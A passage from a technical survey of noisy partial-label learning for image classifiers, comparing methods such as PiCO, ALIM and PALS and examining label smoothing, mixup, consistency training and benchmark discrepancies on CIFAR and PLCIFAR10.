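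The method next rebuilds the sets. For clean images it chooses labels from inside the original set, and for noisy images from outside it. In both cases it keeps label *j* if

$$b_j > \frac{\max_k b_k}{\beta}$$

This rule comes from minimising the set's size minus a reward for the probability it covers. At β = 2, a label must be at least half as probable as the most probable one to be included. The noisy donkey photograph, whose outside labels are donkey and deer, gets the new set {donkey}. The clean photograph also keeps only donkey.

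For each uncertain image, the method adds the most probable label from outside the candidate set and removes the least probable existing candidate. The donkey photograph's set would change from {mule, horse} to {mule, donkey} at this stage. Taken literally, this rule would replace the only label in a one-label set. If that label was correct, the image would become a noisy example until the method reclassified it. Such mistakes needn't last, because the method rebuilds every set from the original at each epoch.

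Peng added the method to three partial label methods and compared it with ALIM. The table shows accuracy at η = 0.3, with the better version of ALIM in each case.

| Base method | CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.5: alone | With ALIM | With Peng's method | CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.05: alone | With ALIM | With Peng's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | 49.95 | 79.89 | 93.27 | 46.60 | 72.14 | 73.68 |
| CR-DPLL | 56.40 | 68.57 | 83.40 | 58.26 | 67.30 | 72.39 |
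| PaPi | 73.06 | 90.50 | 95.41 | 62.72 | 78.79 | 79.88 |

(The 73.06 comes from Peng's main comparison, because the table for the added methods repeats PaPi's CIFAR-100 scores under CIFAR-10.)

Peng's method outperforms ALIM by a wider margin in harder settings. With PaPi on CIFAR-100 at *q* = 0.1 and η = 0.4, it reaches 78.10%, compared with 63.02% for ALIM. On three sets of human annotations, where 7% to 14% of the candidate sets omit the true label, it leads by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

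Part of the advantage probably comes from BLIP-2, which ALIM doesn't use. Peng's ablation keeps the pretrained features, so their contribution is unknown. It does show that rebuilding the candidate sets improves accuracy. When the method left clean sets at full length and gave each noisy image all the labels outside its set, accuracy fell by 14.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 on CIFAR-100. Using a single threshold from the start lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 but barely lowered it on CIFAR-10.

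The scores for ALIM also differ between papers. Without ALIM, PRODEN and RC have almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 at *q* = 0.5, but ALIM raises it to 79.89% in Peng's experiments and only 56.75% in those of Xu and colleagues. Peng may have used ALIM's optional mixup, which was not used for the 56.75% result.

### Removing labels as well as adding them

*FREDIS* (2023) also moves labels in both directions. Its disambiguation step removes labels that look wrong from the candidate set, and its refinement step adds labels that look correct. The paper proves that the resulting classifier eventually approaches the best possible one. In Peng's comparison, however, FREDIS reached only 79.73% on CIFAR-10 at *q* = 0.5 and η = 0.3, while ALIM reached 90.71%. On CIFAR-100 at *q* = 0.05, FREDIS did no better than PaPi, which has no defence against noisy sets. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2024) extended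 label refinement in *ULAREF*, a single framework for several kinds of inaccurate labels.

Pruning only removes labels, and *Candidate Label Set Pruning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this once, before training. The method finds each image's nearest neighbours with BLIP-2. For each of the image's candidate labels, it counts the neighbours whose candidate sets omit that label, then removes the labels with the highest counts. On CIFAR-100 at *q* = 0.1, this cut the average set from 10.9 labels to 5.0 and raised PiCO's accuracy from 56.80% to 72.51%.

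Pruning can delete the true label from a candidate set and so create a noisy example. This happened to 0.5% of the images in that test, but to 5.2% on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of more complicated real photographs. Accuracy fell in 4 of 149 comparisons. He and colleagues suspect that the methods in those four, which train for 500 epochs or more, eventually overfitted the sets that had lost their true label.

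The method also assumes that each set already contains the true label. It always removes at least one label from a set of two or more, so it would leave the donkey photograph with either mule or horse as its only candidate. Pruning noisy sets is therefore safe only after another step has restored the missing true labels.

### Candidate sets made from single noisy labels

Some methods for ordinary noisy labels create candidate sets, because a set of likely classes is more likely to include the true class than a single noisy label is. *CA2C*, by Sheng, Sun and colleagues, trains two networks on the given labels for a warm-up period and then stops using those labels. After that, the second network's two most probable classes for each image become the first network's candidates, while the second network learns to reject the classes to which the first assigns low probability. A running count of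 how often each class has been a candidate determines the first network's target, so an occasional bad prediction has little effect. On CIFAR-100 with 80% of the labels corrupted at random, training each network on labels from the other raised accuracy from 28.53% to 35.90%, and weighting images by these counts raised it to 40.97%. The generated sets can still omit the true class, and if both networks keep making the same mistake, the count will reinforce it.

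## Softer targets, label smoothing and mixup

A repair method can add a wrong label to a candidate set, and a method without repair can select a wrong candidate. Either way, the damage depends on how strongly the network fits that label. Several techniques limit this by shifting the target slowly, keeping some weight on every class, or blending training images. Most methods for noisy candidate sets use at least one of these techniques.

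### Moving the target slowly

PiCO picks a label by finding the candidate whose prototype is closest to the image's embedding, but it doesn't adopt that label at once. The pseudo-target *s* starts with equal weights on the candidates and then follows a moving average:

$$s \leftarrow \phi s + (1-\phi) z$$

Here *z* gives a weight of 1 to the closest candidate and 0 to every other class. PiCO makes this update once per epoch for each image.

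Suppose φ = 0.9 and the donkey photograph, whose candidates are mule and horse, is always closest to the mule prototype. Mule's weight starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.55, 0.595 and 0.636 in the first three updates. It reaches 0.83 after ten and 0.95 after 22. PRODEN would have given mule 0.67 in its first update.

The delay leaves time for the favored label to change. If the photograph moved closer to the horse prototype after those 22 updates, horse would overtake mule seven updates later. A single odd prediction shifts only a tenth of the weight.

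Wang and colleagues tested different values of φ on CIFAR-100 with *q* = 0.05 and no noise, and 0.9 gave the best accuracy. Lower values reduced accuracy, particularly early in training. Setting φ = 0, which adopts the closest candidate immediately, was still competitive but clearly worse. Setting φ = 1 keeps the weights equal throughout training and produced the severe overfitting mentioned earlier. In their main experiments, they lowered φ steadily from 0.95 to 0.8 so that the target moves slowly while the embeddings are poor and faster once the embeddings improve.

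Wang and colleagues also tried a moving average of soft probabilities, calculated from the similarities to the prototypes, and accuracy fell, so slow updating isn't the whole explanation. With similarities of 0.6 to mule and 0.5 to horse, those probabilities are 0.81 and 0.19 at PiCO's temperature, and the target would settle at those values. The original rule keeps shifting weight until one label has nearly all of it.

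In *What Makes Partial-Label Learning Algorithms Effective?*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same gradual change from equal weights to a single label in every successful method they examined. They reduced a leading method to a simple version in which two altered copies of an image supply each other's targets, then varied how the target changes. All the candidate sets contained the true label. On mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the wrong candidates depended on the image. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

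| How the target changes | CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.05 | CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.1 | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually, with every batch | 79.70 | 79.62 | 54.71 |
| Gradually, once per epoch | 79.30 | 79.11 | 53.44 |
| Equal weights for 50 epochs, then one fixed label | 78.65 | 76.22 | 36.71 |
| One label from the start | 78.25 | 33.22 | 34.59 |

With small candidate sets and random wrong labels, the schedule for committing to one label hardly matters. With larger sets, committing at the start works very badly because the first choice is close to random. Committing after 50 epochs works on CIFAR-100 but fails on mini-ImageNet.

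Training on equal weights for too long can also reduce accuracy. When Lv and colleagues did this on Fashion-MNIST, validation accuracy began to fall at around epoch 50. They got slightly better results by ending the equal-weights phase at about epoch 5, when validation accuracy reached a local peak. They then let each image leave the phase separately, once the network's prediction for it was stable and confident. This generally helped, but never by as much as two points.

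A moving average over the candidates can't give weight to a label missing from the set, because *z* always selects a candidate. The weight on donkey stays at zero, as it does under PRODEN, and φ only changes how the weight is divided among the wrong candidates. This is why PiCO+ needs guessed labels for suspect images. For the same reason, the φ sweep, which used clean sets, is weak evidence for the best value on noisy ones.

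### Keeping some weight on every class

Label smoothing does give the missing class some weight. It takes a single chosen label and spreads a fraction *r* of the target evenly over all *C* classes:

$$s_j = (1-r)\,e_j + \frac{r}{C}$$

where $e_j$ is 1 for the chosen label and 0 otherwise. With four classes and *r* = 0.5, the chosen label gets 0.625 and each of the others gets 0.125.

Suppose a method has wrongly chosen mule for the donkey photograph, and the network still predicts 0.60 for donkey and 0.20 for mule. Without smoothing, training pushes mule up with a strength of 0.80 and donkey down with a strength of 0.60. With smoothing, the strengths are 0.425 and 0.475. The push on donkey is only a little weaker, but training now stops lowering donkey at 0.125 and stops raising mule at 0.625. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such stopping point, because the loss keeps falling as mule's lead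 grows.

The floor shrinks as the number of classes grows. At *C* = 100 and *r* = 0.5, each class that wasn't chosen gets only 0.005, and the main effect of smoothing is to cap the chosen label at 0.505. Donkey gets the same 0.005 as every other unchosen class, so smoothing alone can't identify it as the missing label.

### How PALS works

PALS combines smoothing with a vote among neighbours. Saravanan, Manwani and Gandhi introduced it in the 2024 preprint of *Pseudo-labelling meets Label Smoothing for Noisy Partial Label Learning* and published a workshop version in 2025. It has no warm-up, and every epoch goes through the same steps:

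1. For each image, find the 15 training images with the most similar embeddings. Each neighbour votes for all the labels in its candidate set, with a weight equal to its similarity. The winner is the image's provisional label.
2. Let the neighbours vote again, this time only for their own provisional labels, and rescale the totals into class probabilities.
3. For each class, select the images with the highest probability of belonging to it, provided that the class is in their candidate sets. Every class has the same maximum number of images.
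4. Train the network on the selected images with smoothed labels at *r* = 0.5.
5. If the network's top prediction for an image is confident enough, add that class to the image's original candidate set for the next epoch.

The maximum in step 3 keeps easy classes from crowding out hard ones. For each class, PALS counts the images that have it as their most probable class and also include it in their candidate sets. It sets the maximum to the 25th percentile of these counts. As the network improves, the counts rise and PALS selects more images.

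Suppose, for simplicity, that the donkey photograph has five neighbours instead of 15:

| Neighbour's candidate set | Similarity |
|---|---|
| donkey, horse | 0.9 |
| donkey | 0.9 |
| donkey, mule | 0.8 |
| mule, deer | 0.8 |
| donkey, deer | 0.7 |

Donkey gets 3.3 votes, mule 1.6, deer 1.5 and horse 0.9, so the provisional label is donkey. If the fourth neighbour's provisional label is mule and the others' are donkey, the second vote gives donkey a probability of 0.80 and mule 0.20.

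Donkey isn't in the photograph's candidate set, so PALS can't select it as a donkey yet. PALS could select it as a mule, but its score of 0.20 would rarely be higher than those of real mules, so it probably isn't selected in this epoch. The network, trained on other donkeys, then gives the photograph 0.60 for donkey, which is enough to add donkey to the set. In the next epoch, PALS can select the photograph with the right label.

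The confidence threshold for adding a label falls from 0.45 to 0.35 during training. UPLLRS requires a confidence of 0.95 before it trains on a prediction, but that threshold would block almost everything here, because a network that fits its smoothed targets perfectly on CIFAR-100 gives its top class only 0.505.

PALS also redoes the addition each epoch, starting from the original set, so a wrong addition disappears unless the network repeats it. IRNet, by contrast, keeps every label it adds.

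### How many of the chosen labels are right

Saravanan and colleagues counted correct selections on CIFAR-100 with *q* = 0.05 and η = 0.3. In the first epoch, PALS selected 7,211 of the 50,000 images, and 4,036 (56%) of the chosen labels were right. A random pick from each candidate set would be right about 14% of the time. The embeddings then came from an untrained network, so even its crude measure of image similarity must be useful when combined with the candidate sets.

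By the end, PALS had selected 45,285 images, of which 40,330 (89%) had the right label. Only about 35,000 images had the true label in their original sets. Since PALS selects labels only from the current set, at least about 5,000 of the correct labels must have come from step 5.

The other 4,955 selected images still had wrong labels, and smoothing has to limit their effect on training. The table shows how much removing smoothing affects CIFAR-100 accuracy, in per cent, at *q* = 0.05.

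| Smoothing *r* | η = 0.3 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.64 | 65.63 |
| 0.4 | 78.19 | 74.41 |
| 0.5 | 77.61 | 75.15 |
| 0.6 | 76.87 | 74.17 |

In the PALS ablations, removing label smoothing lowers accuracy by 9.5 points at η = 0.5, more than any other change, and by 2 points at η = 0.3.

Some of the larger loss may be indirect. Without smoothing, the network becomes much more confident, so more of its predictions, including wrong ones, pass a threshold of 0.35 or 0.45. The paper doesn't mention raising the thresholds for the runs without smoothing. If they stayed the same, those runs also had worse candidate sets, so part of the measured benefit of smoothing came from better candidate sets.

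The best *r* appears to rise with the noise, from 0.4 to 0.5, and too much smoothing appears to lower accuracy when there is less noise. At η = 0.3, raising *r* from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers accuracy by 1.3 points. This evidence is thin, because changing the number of neighbours from 25 to 50 made the same difference at η = 0.3, and Saravanan and colleagues dismiss that difference as statistically insignificant. They didn't test PALS without smoothing on clean sets, where the loss of accuracy from smoothing should be easiest to see.

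The other PALS ablations had smaller effects. At η = 0.5, skipping the first vote and letting neighbours vote directly with their candidate sets lowered accuracy from 75.15% to 72.86%. Raising the selection percentile from 25 to 75, which admits more doubtful images, lowered it to 72.24%. Replacing ResNet-18 with a much wider network raised it to 78.18%. A larger network therefore doesn't seem to harm PALS as it harmed ordinary cross-entropy training, although the ablation doesn't show which part of PALS is responsible.

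### Does theory support heavy smoothing?

For single noisy labels, theory gives arguments both for and against label smoothing. Suppose that in a group of very similar donkey photographs, 70% are labelled donkey and 10% each are labelled mule, horse and deer. A network that can't tell the photographs apart learns their average target, which the table shows for different values of *r*.

| Smoothing *r* | Donkey | Each other class |
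|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.925 | 0.025 |

Donkey leads in every row, so smoothing narrows its lead without changing the prediction. A negative *r* widens the lead and nearly cancels the noise. At *r* = −0.67 the average would be exactly 1 for donkey and 0 for the rest, and more noise would require a more negative *r*.

*To Smooth or Not?* (2021) reports this pattern in experiments on several benchmarks with single noisy labels. The best smoothing rate moved from positive to negative as the noise increased, which is the reverse of the trend in PALS. Negative smoothing also made a CIFAR-10 network more confident when it was right and less confident when it was wrong.

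The calculation changes if the network can tell the photographs apart and memorises each label separately. The photograph with the wrong label "mule" then has a target of 1.375 for mule at *r* = −0.5, which is worse than no smoothing at all. At *r* = 0.5, the target is 0.625. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) analyses memorisation of this kind. It compares smoothing with loss correction, which uses the estimated probabilities of each labelling error to undo the noise. Correction does better when an image occurs often enough in the data for its correct labels to outnumber the wrong ones. For an image that occurs once, with a wrong label, correction memorises the error, while smoothing offsets part of it. The paper therefore describes smoothing as a safe choice for rare examples and for very high noise. (According to *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023),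 smoothing has shown benefits similar to those of loss correction.)

PALS is closer to this second case, since its photographs are nearly all different and it trains for 500 epochs. The two sets of experiments might also disagree for the simpler reason that they define the noise rate differently. In *To Smooth or Not?*, it describes the labels that the network trains on, whereas η in PALS describes the candidate sets, and the labels chosen from them are much cleaner. At η = 0.3, only 11% of the chosen labels were wrong at the end of training. The advice in PALS to set *r* above the noise rate therefore compares *r* with η, although the smoothed loss is computed on the chosen labels.

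A different argument connects smoothing to the bounded losses. Shoham, Avidor and Israel (2021), in *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise*, prove that a loss with a smoothing term becomes symmetric as the weight on that term goes to infinity. A loss is symmetric if its sum over all the labels is constant. For cross-entropy, that sum is flattest where all the classes have equal probability, and strong smoothing keeps the network near that point. The result suggests using *r* to adjust the loss between cross-entropy, which learns fast and memorises, and something more like MAE. However, the result describes a limit, and at *r* = 0.5 the loss is still some way from it.

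In *Does Label Smoothing Help Deep Partial Label Learning?*, Gong, Bisht and Xu (2024) derive bounds on the expected loss and an optimal smoothing rate for ordinary partial labels. Smoothing rates close to this optimum gave the best results in their experiments. The noise they study consists of wrong labels inside the candidate set, so the optimum doesn't carry over directly to sets without the true label.

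### Blending images

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and of their targets:

$$x_m = \sigma x_i + (1-\sigma) x_j, \qquad s_m = \sigma s_i + (1-\sigma) s_j$$

The weight σ is random. PALS draws it uniformly between 0 and 1, while PiCO+ tends to produce more even blends, with about three quarters of its weights between 0.3 and 0.7.

PRODEN gives the noisy donkey photograph targets of 0.67 for mule and 0.33 for horse. Blending it at σ = 0.6 with a deer photograph whose target is correct gives targets of 0.4 for mule, 0.4 for deer and 0.2 for horse. In the next epoch, the noisy photograph might be blended at σ = 0.3 with the clean donkey photograph, whose targets are 0.86 for donkey and 0.14 for horse. That blend has targets of 0.6 for donkey, 0.2 for mule and 0.2 for horse.

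To memorise a wrong label, a network has to link it to details of one particular photograph. Without mixup, it trains on nearly the same photograph and a similar target in every epoch. Mixup makes this link harder to learn by fading the photograph by a different amount each time, overlaying a different picture and changing the target. It interferes less with learning the features that many donkey photographs share, because those features appear in thousands of blends.

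The protection mixup gives depends on what else the method trains on. Xu and colleagues add the mixup loss to ALIM's ordinary loss, so the network still trains on each unblended image with its own target. PiCO+ does the same for the images it selects. The complete version of PALS trains only on blended images.

Mixup doesn't correct the target. In the first blend above, donkey has no weight, although most of the picture is a donkey. In the second, donkey has weight only because the partner was a donkey. Averaged over many partners, the noisy photograph still contributes its 0.67 for mule, so the network trains on the same wrong label in a form that is harder to memorize.

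Wang and colleagues tested mixup both with and without label noise. It raised accuracy by 2.92 points when added to PiCO+ on noisy CIFAR-10 sets, and by 1.05 points for a network trained on the true labels. So perhaps a third of the gain is a general improvement unrelated to wrong labels. This split is rough, because a network trained on true labels makes few errors and has less to gain.

### Consistency between copies of an image

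Consistency regularisation trains a network to give the same answer for differently altered copies of an image. CR-DPLL builds its target from the geometric mean of the predictions for all the copies. For *A* copies $x_1, \dots, x_A$,

$$s_j \propto \left(\prod_{a=1}^{A} f_j(x_a)\right)^{1/A} \ \text{ for } j \in Y, \qquad s_j = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The geometric mean favours labels that receive a high probability on every copy. Suppose mule gets 0.40 on one copy and 0.10 on another, while horse gets 0.20 on both. An ordinary average would put mule ahead, at 0.25 to 0.20, but both geometric means are 0.20. The target is still zero outside the candidate set, so if the true label is missing from the set, the model learns to predict the same wrong label for every copy.

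PALS has a simpler version, which gives a weakly and a strongly altered copy of each image the same smoothed label. It blends each copy only with others altered to the same degree. The ablation tested mixup and consistency separately on CIFAR-100 at *q* = 0.05.

| Mixup | Consistency | η = 0.3 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 73.30 | 71.41 |
| no | yes | 74.33 | 72.51 |
| yes | no | 75.91 | 73.12 |
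| yes | yes | 77.61 | 75.15 |

Mixup alone adds 2.6 points at η = 0.3 and 1.7 at η = 0.5. Consistency alone adds about 1 point at both noise rates, and the two together add slightly more than the sum of their separate gains. Mixup matters more than smoothing at η = 0.3, where the complete method drops 3.3 points without mixup and 2.0 without smoothing. Smoothing matters more at η = 0.5, where the method drops 2.6 points without mixup and 9.5 without smoothing.

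URRL lost between 7 and 8 points without its consistency loss, but the consistency loss was also the only part that trained the classifier to match URRL's label weights. In PALS, the classifier still has a target when consistency is removed, so the PALS result better estimates the effect of consistency alone.

Lv and colleagues doubt that consistency matters much, even on clean sets. They replaced the two copies in their simplified method with one copy that supplies its own target, which amounts to PRODEN's rule with augmented images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 79.70% to 79.38% at *q* = 0.05 and from 79.62% to 78.19% at *q* = 0.1. On mini-ImageNet, it rose slightly. Removing augmentation lowered accuracy far more, to 60.18% at *q* = 0.05.

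They then tested whether augmentation helps the network find the true label among the candidates or only helps it learn better features. On Fashion-MNIST, using predictions for the original image as targets for the altered copy worked about as well as using two altered copies. Using predictions for the altered copy as targets for the original did much worse. Alterations can remove the details that distinguish the true label, so they are useful in the images a network trains on but harmful in the images used to predict the targets. UPLLRS follows this pattern when it reuses rejected images.

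### How much of the progress comes from mixup

Because mixup helps almost any method, it can make comparisons misleading. Xu and colleagues observed that much of the improvement in their results came from mixup rather than from innovations in the methods, so they ran PiCO+ and both versions of ALIM with and without it. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.5, η = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.5, η = 0.3 | CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.05, η = 0.1 | CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.05, η = 0.3 |
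|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiCO+ | 91.07 → 93.56 | 84.08 → 88.21 | 69.40 → 73.06 | 62.24 → 67.56 |
| ALIM-Scale | 92.52 → 94.71 | 86.51 → 90.63 | 73.77 → 76.86 | 71.68 → 75.67 |
| ALIM-Onehot | 92.67 → 95.19 | 89.80 → 92.26 | 72.28 → 76.87 | 70.05 → 74.49 |

Mixup adds 2.2 to 5.3 points, often more than the difference between methods. On CIFAR-10 at η = 0.3, ALIM-Scale beats PiCO+ by 2.4 points whether both use mixup or neither does. But PiCO+ with mixup beats ALIM-Scale without it by 1.7 points, so a comparison that ignores mixup can reverse the ranking.

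Mixup's gain for PiCO+ and ALIM-Scale is larger at the higher noise rate, as expected if mixup limits memorisation. ALIM-Scale's gain on CIFAR-100 reaches 7.5 points at η = 0.5, from 64.74% to 72.26%. ALIM-Onehot doesn't show the same trend between η = 0.1 and η = 0.3, possibly because its repairs already deal with more of the noisy images on CIFAR-10.

Lv and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for ordinary partial labels. They say mixup is one of the borrowed techniques that raise benchmark scores mainly by improving the network's features, and they attribute most of the success in choosing between candidate labels to the gradual change in targets. Wang and colleagues retested existing algorithms in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (2025) and also found that some early, simple algorithms can outperform many later, more complicated ones. They found that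 experimental settings differ widely between papers.

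## How the methods compare on benchmarks and real annotations

The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of six of the methods described so far, at the same nominal settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Where a cell has two figures, the first is without mixup and the second is with it.

| Method | CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.5, η = 0.3 | CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.05, η = 0.3 | CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.05, η = 0.5 |
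|---|---|---|---|
| PiCO | 68.75 | 58.18 | 35.51 |
| PiCO+ | 84.08 → 88.21 | 62.24 → 67.56 | 45.29 → 60.50 |
| IRNet | 86.19 | 68.09 | – |
| UPLLRS | 91.55 | 70.31 | 64.78 |
| ALIM-Scale | 86.51 → 90.63 | 71.68 → 75.67 | 64.74 → 72.26 |
| ALIM-Onehot | 89.80 → 92.26 | 70.05 → 74.49 | 63.39 → 69.59 |
| PALS | 92.08 → 94.18 | 73.30 → 77.61 | 71.41 → 74.79 |

Most of these figures come from Xu and colleagues' ALIM experiments. The UPLLRS figures originally come from Shi and colleagues. The PALS figures and the 45.29% for PiCO+ come from *Pseudo-labelling meets Label Smoothing for Noisy Partial Label Learning*. The first PALS figure in each cell is for PALS without consistency training.

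PALS leads in every column. On CIFAR-100 at η = 0.5, it beats ALIM-Scale by 6.7 points without mixup but by only 2.5 with mixup. Mixup probably gives ALIM some of the protection that PALS already gets from label smoothing.

Peng's 2025 method reached 94.54% on CIFAR-10 and 80.17% on CIFAR-100 in the first two settings. It was level with PALS on CIFAR-10, where its standard deviation over three runs was 1.84 points, and 2.6 points ahead on CIFAR-100. The pretrained features may account for the whole difference, because Peng's method finds neighbours with the pretrained BLIP-2 model, while PALS learns its features from the noisy data. Peng didn't include PALS in the comparison.

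### Two scores for PiCO

On CIFAR-10 at *q* = 0.5 and η = 0.3, PiCO scores 68.75% in the experiments of Xu and colleagues and 84.48% in those of Shi and colleagues. Most of the differences in training should have pushed the scores the other way. Shi and colleagues trained on 40,000 images, whereas Xu and colleagues returned their validation images to the training set and used all 50,000. Shi and colleagues also used WideResNet-28-2, which has far fewer weights than the usual ResNet-18. (Xu and colleagues don't name their network.)

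Augmentation and the stopping rule are both unlikely causes. Shi and colleagues kept the settings recommended for PiCO. They stopped their runs early, but Lian and colleagues list the same 68.75% as PiCO's best accuracy during training, so stopping at a better epoch couldn't have raised it.

The remaining difference is the noise. At a nominal rate of 30%, the swap procedure used by Xu and colleagues makes 30% of the sets noisy, but the flip procedure used by Shi and colleagues may leave only 15% noisy, because the true label can return to the set. We can check this by estimating the score at 15% noise as the midpoint between the scores that Xu and colleagues report at 10% and 20%, and estimating the score at 25% in the same way for the runs with a nominal rate of 50%.

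| Method, nominal η | Noisy sets if the label can return | Score from Shi and colleagues | Midpoint from Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiCO, 0.3 | 15% | 84.48 | 85.3 |
| PiCO, 0.5 | 25% | 74.68 | 75.6 |
| CR-DPLL, 0.3 | 15% | 86.78 | 86.7 |
| CR-DPLL, 0.5 | 25% | 78.31 | 78.0 |
| RC, 0.3 | 15% | 54.55 | 66.1 |
| RC, 0.5 | 25% | 42.43 | 54.7 |

For PiCO and CR-DPLL, the midpoints are within a point of the reported scores. This is good evidence that the true label returns in the data of Shi and colleagues, and that the noise procedure accounts for nearly all of PiCO's 15.7-point gap. RC scores about 12 points below its midpoints at both rates, so something else in the training must have hurt it. Shi and colleagues trained RC with the strong augmentation from CR-DPLL, which RC was not designed for, and early stopping may have cut its runs short.

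The same correction changes how UPLLRS ranks in the first table. Its 91.55% on CIFAR-10 was probably measured on data with 15% noisy sets. The midpoint scores at that noise rate are 91.1% for IRNet and 92.3% for ALIM-Onehot, both without mixup. UPLLRS's five-point lead over IRNet therefore nearly disappears. The CIFAR-100 scores for UPLLRS need little correction, because at *q* = 0.05 the true label returns to the set only one time in twenty.

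### Differences that the noise doesn't explain

Peng reports a third score for CR-DPLL in nominally the same setting, 56.78%, compared with 73.78% in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. Peng drops the true label without replacing it, but at *q* = 0.5 this still leaves about 30% of the sets noisy, as in Xu and colleagues' data. PRODEN scores 49.38% in Peng's experiments, and the nearly identical RC scores 49.74% in Xu and colleagues', so Peng's data can't be much harder, and Peng presumably trained CR-DPLL differently.

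FREDIS's reported results vary nearly as much, with 65.15% in the PALS paper and 79.73% in Peng's. Comparing FREDIS's result from one paper with PiCO's from the other could make FREDIS look either worse than PiCO or well ahead of it.

Classical partial label learning has the same problem. In the paper introducing the PLENCH benchmark, Wang and colleagues compared published results on two datasets for naming faces in news and sports pictures. Two papers used the same implementations, networks and datasets but ranked the algorithms differently. Wang and colleagues suspect that small differences in data splits, preprocessing and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) caused the disagreement.

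### Tuning with labels that users don't have

Xu and colleagues used accuracy on correctly labelled validation images to choose among six values of ALIM's λ and five starting epochs. They then restored those images' candidate sets and retrained on all the images. Peng did the same. ALIM's adaptive version requires the noise rate instead of a search over λ, and on a synthetic benchmark the experimenter knows that rate exactly.

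PALS depends less on such information. Saravanan and colleagues kept the same settings at every partial rate and noise rate, although following their advice on the smoothing rate requires knowing roughly how many sets are noisy.

Tuning may be a poor use of correctly labelled images. On their human annotations, Wang and colleagues got higher accuracy for many algorithms that need little tuning when they kept the default settings and added the validation images to the training set instead of using them for tuning. A method tuned on 5,000 true labels should therefore be compared with simpler methods that train on those labels, and the CIFAR results above don't include that comparison.

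### How PLENCH selects models without true labels

PLENCH compares 27 algorithms on nine tabular datasets and two image datasets. Only three of them, FREDIS, ALIM and PiCO+, include a defence against noisy sets. Wang and colleagues choose both the hyperparameters and the training checkpoint to keep using validation examples that have only candidate sets.

They propose two scores for this. Let $\hat y$ be the class that the network predicts for a validation image and *P* the total probability that it gives to the candidates. The covering rate (CR) counts how often the prediction falls inside the set, and the approximated accuracy (AA) weights each such case by the network's confidence:

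$$\text{CR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \in Y_i], \qquad \text{AA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \in Y_i]\,\frac{f_{\hat y_i}(x_i)}{P_i}$$

The covering rate is the check on held-out images described earlier. Wang and colleagues prove that a classifier with accuracy *a* has an expected covering rate of *a* + (1 − *a*)*q* when every candidate set contains the true label and includes each wrong label with the same probability *q*. Under these conditions, the more accurate of two classifiers has the higher expected covering rate.

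Random noise doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the differences smaller. On CIFAR-10 at *q* = 0.5, a classifier that is 6 points more accurate has a covering rate 3 points higher on clean sets, but only 1 point higher when 30% of the sets are swapped.

The approximated accuracy is more flawed because its theory assumes that no candidate set omits the true label, and its weight is PRODEN's target, which grows as a network becomes overconfident. In the worked example, the score for the donkey photograph rises from 0.76 after two training steps to 0.88 after ten, although the network predicts "mule" both times. The covering rate stays at 1 despite the extra confidence.

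### What happened on PLCIFAR10

The two image datasets, which Wang and colleagues call PLCIFAR10, come from the Mechanical Turk annotations described at the start. PLCIFAR10-Aggregate pools the labels from all ten annotators for each image. Its candidate sets average 4.87 labels, and only 0.13% of the sets omit the true label. PLCIFAR10-Vaguest keeps the largest set that any one annotator gave for each image. These sets are smaller, averaging 3.49 labels, but 17.56% of the sets omit the true label.

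The table gives test accuracy for selected methods, with the model chosen by covering rate. ResNet and DenseNet are two families of convolutional networks. DIRK is a 2024 method for classical candidate sets whose wrong labels depend on the image.

| Method | Aggregate, ResNet | Vaguest, ResNet | Vaguest, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRK | 85.90 | 80.32 | 70.47 |
| CR-DPLL | 81.60 | 76.21 | 70.73 |
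| Averaged GCE | 74.21 | 75.17 | 73.30 |
| PRODEN | 85.95 | 74.95 | 72.73 |
| FREDIS | 85.01 | 74.57 | 71.38 |
| PiCO | 79.20 | 74.06 | 71.76 |
| ALIM | 63.51 | 65.49 | 61.91 |
| PiCO+ | 60.07 | 61.59 | 62.45 |
| Averaged MAE | 55.13 | 55.58 | 57.07 |

The best method depends on the network. On the noisy version, DIRK leads by four points with ResNet, but with DenseNet it scores below PRODEN, and averaged GCE comes first. PRODEN has no defence against noise, yet it is always within three points of FREDIS and usually slightly ahead.

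With ResNet, PRODEN's accuracy is 11 points lower on the noisier version of the data. Of the two bounded losses, averaged GCE gains 1 point and averaged MAE stays level, though MAE is much less accurate overall. The noisier version's smaller candidate sets should help all three methods, so a bounded loss does seem to limit the damage from missing labels.

ALIM and PiCO+ do surprisingly badly. Both trail PiCO by 15 points or more even on the Aggregate version, where almost every candidate set contains the true label, so missing true labels can't be the main reason. ALIM becomes an ordinary partial label method as λ approaches zero, so it shouldn't lose that much with suitable settings. PiCO+ sets aside a fixed share of images as suspect, and nearly all of those would be clean on this version. The poor results may have more to do with how hard these methods are to set up on new data than with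 how they handle missing true labels, but that difficulty is still a serious drawback for someone with real annotations.

The choice of validation score also matters most when sets are noisy. On the Aggregate version, PRODEN with ResNet has an accuracy between 85.77% and 86.03% whichever score is used to select the model. On the Vaguest version, its accuracy is 74.95% with the covering rate but 68.54% with the approximated accuracy. Early stopping with true labels gives 76.94%, only about two points more than the covering rate, which doesn't require them.

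### Similar-looking classes

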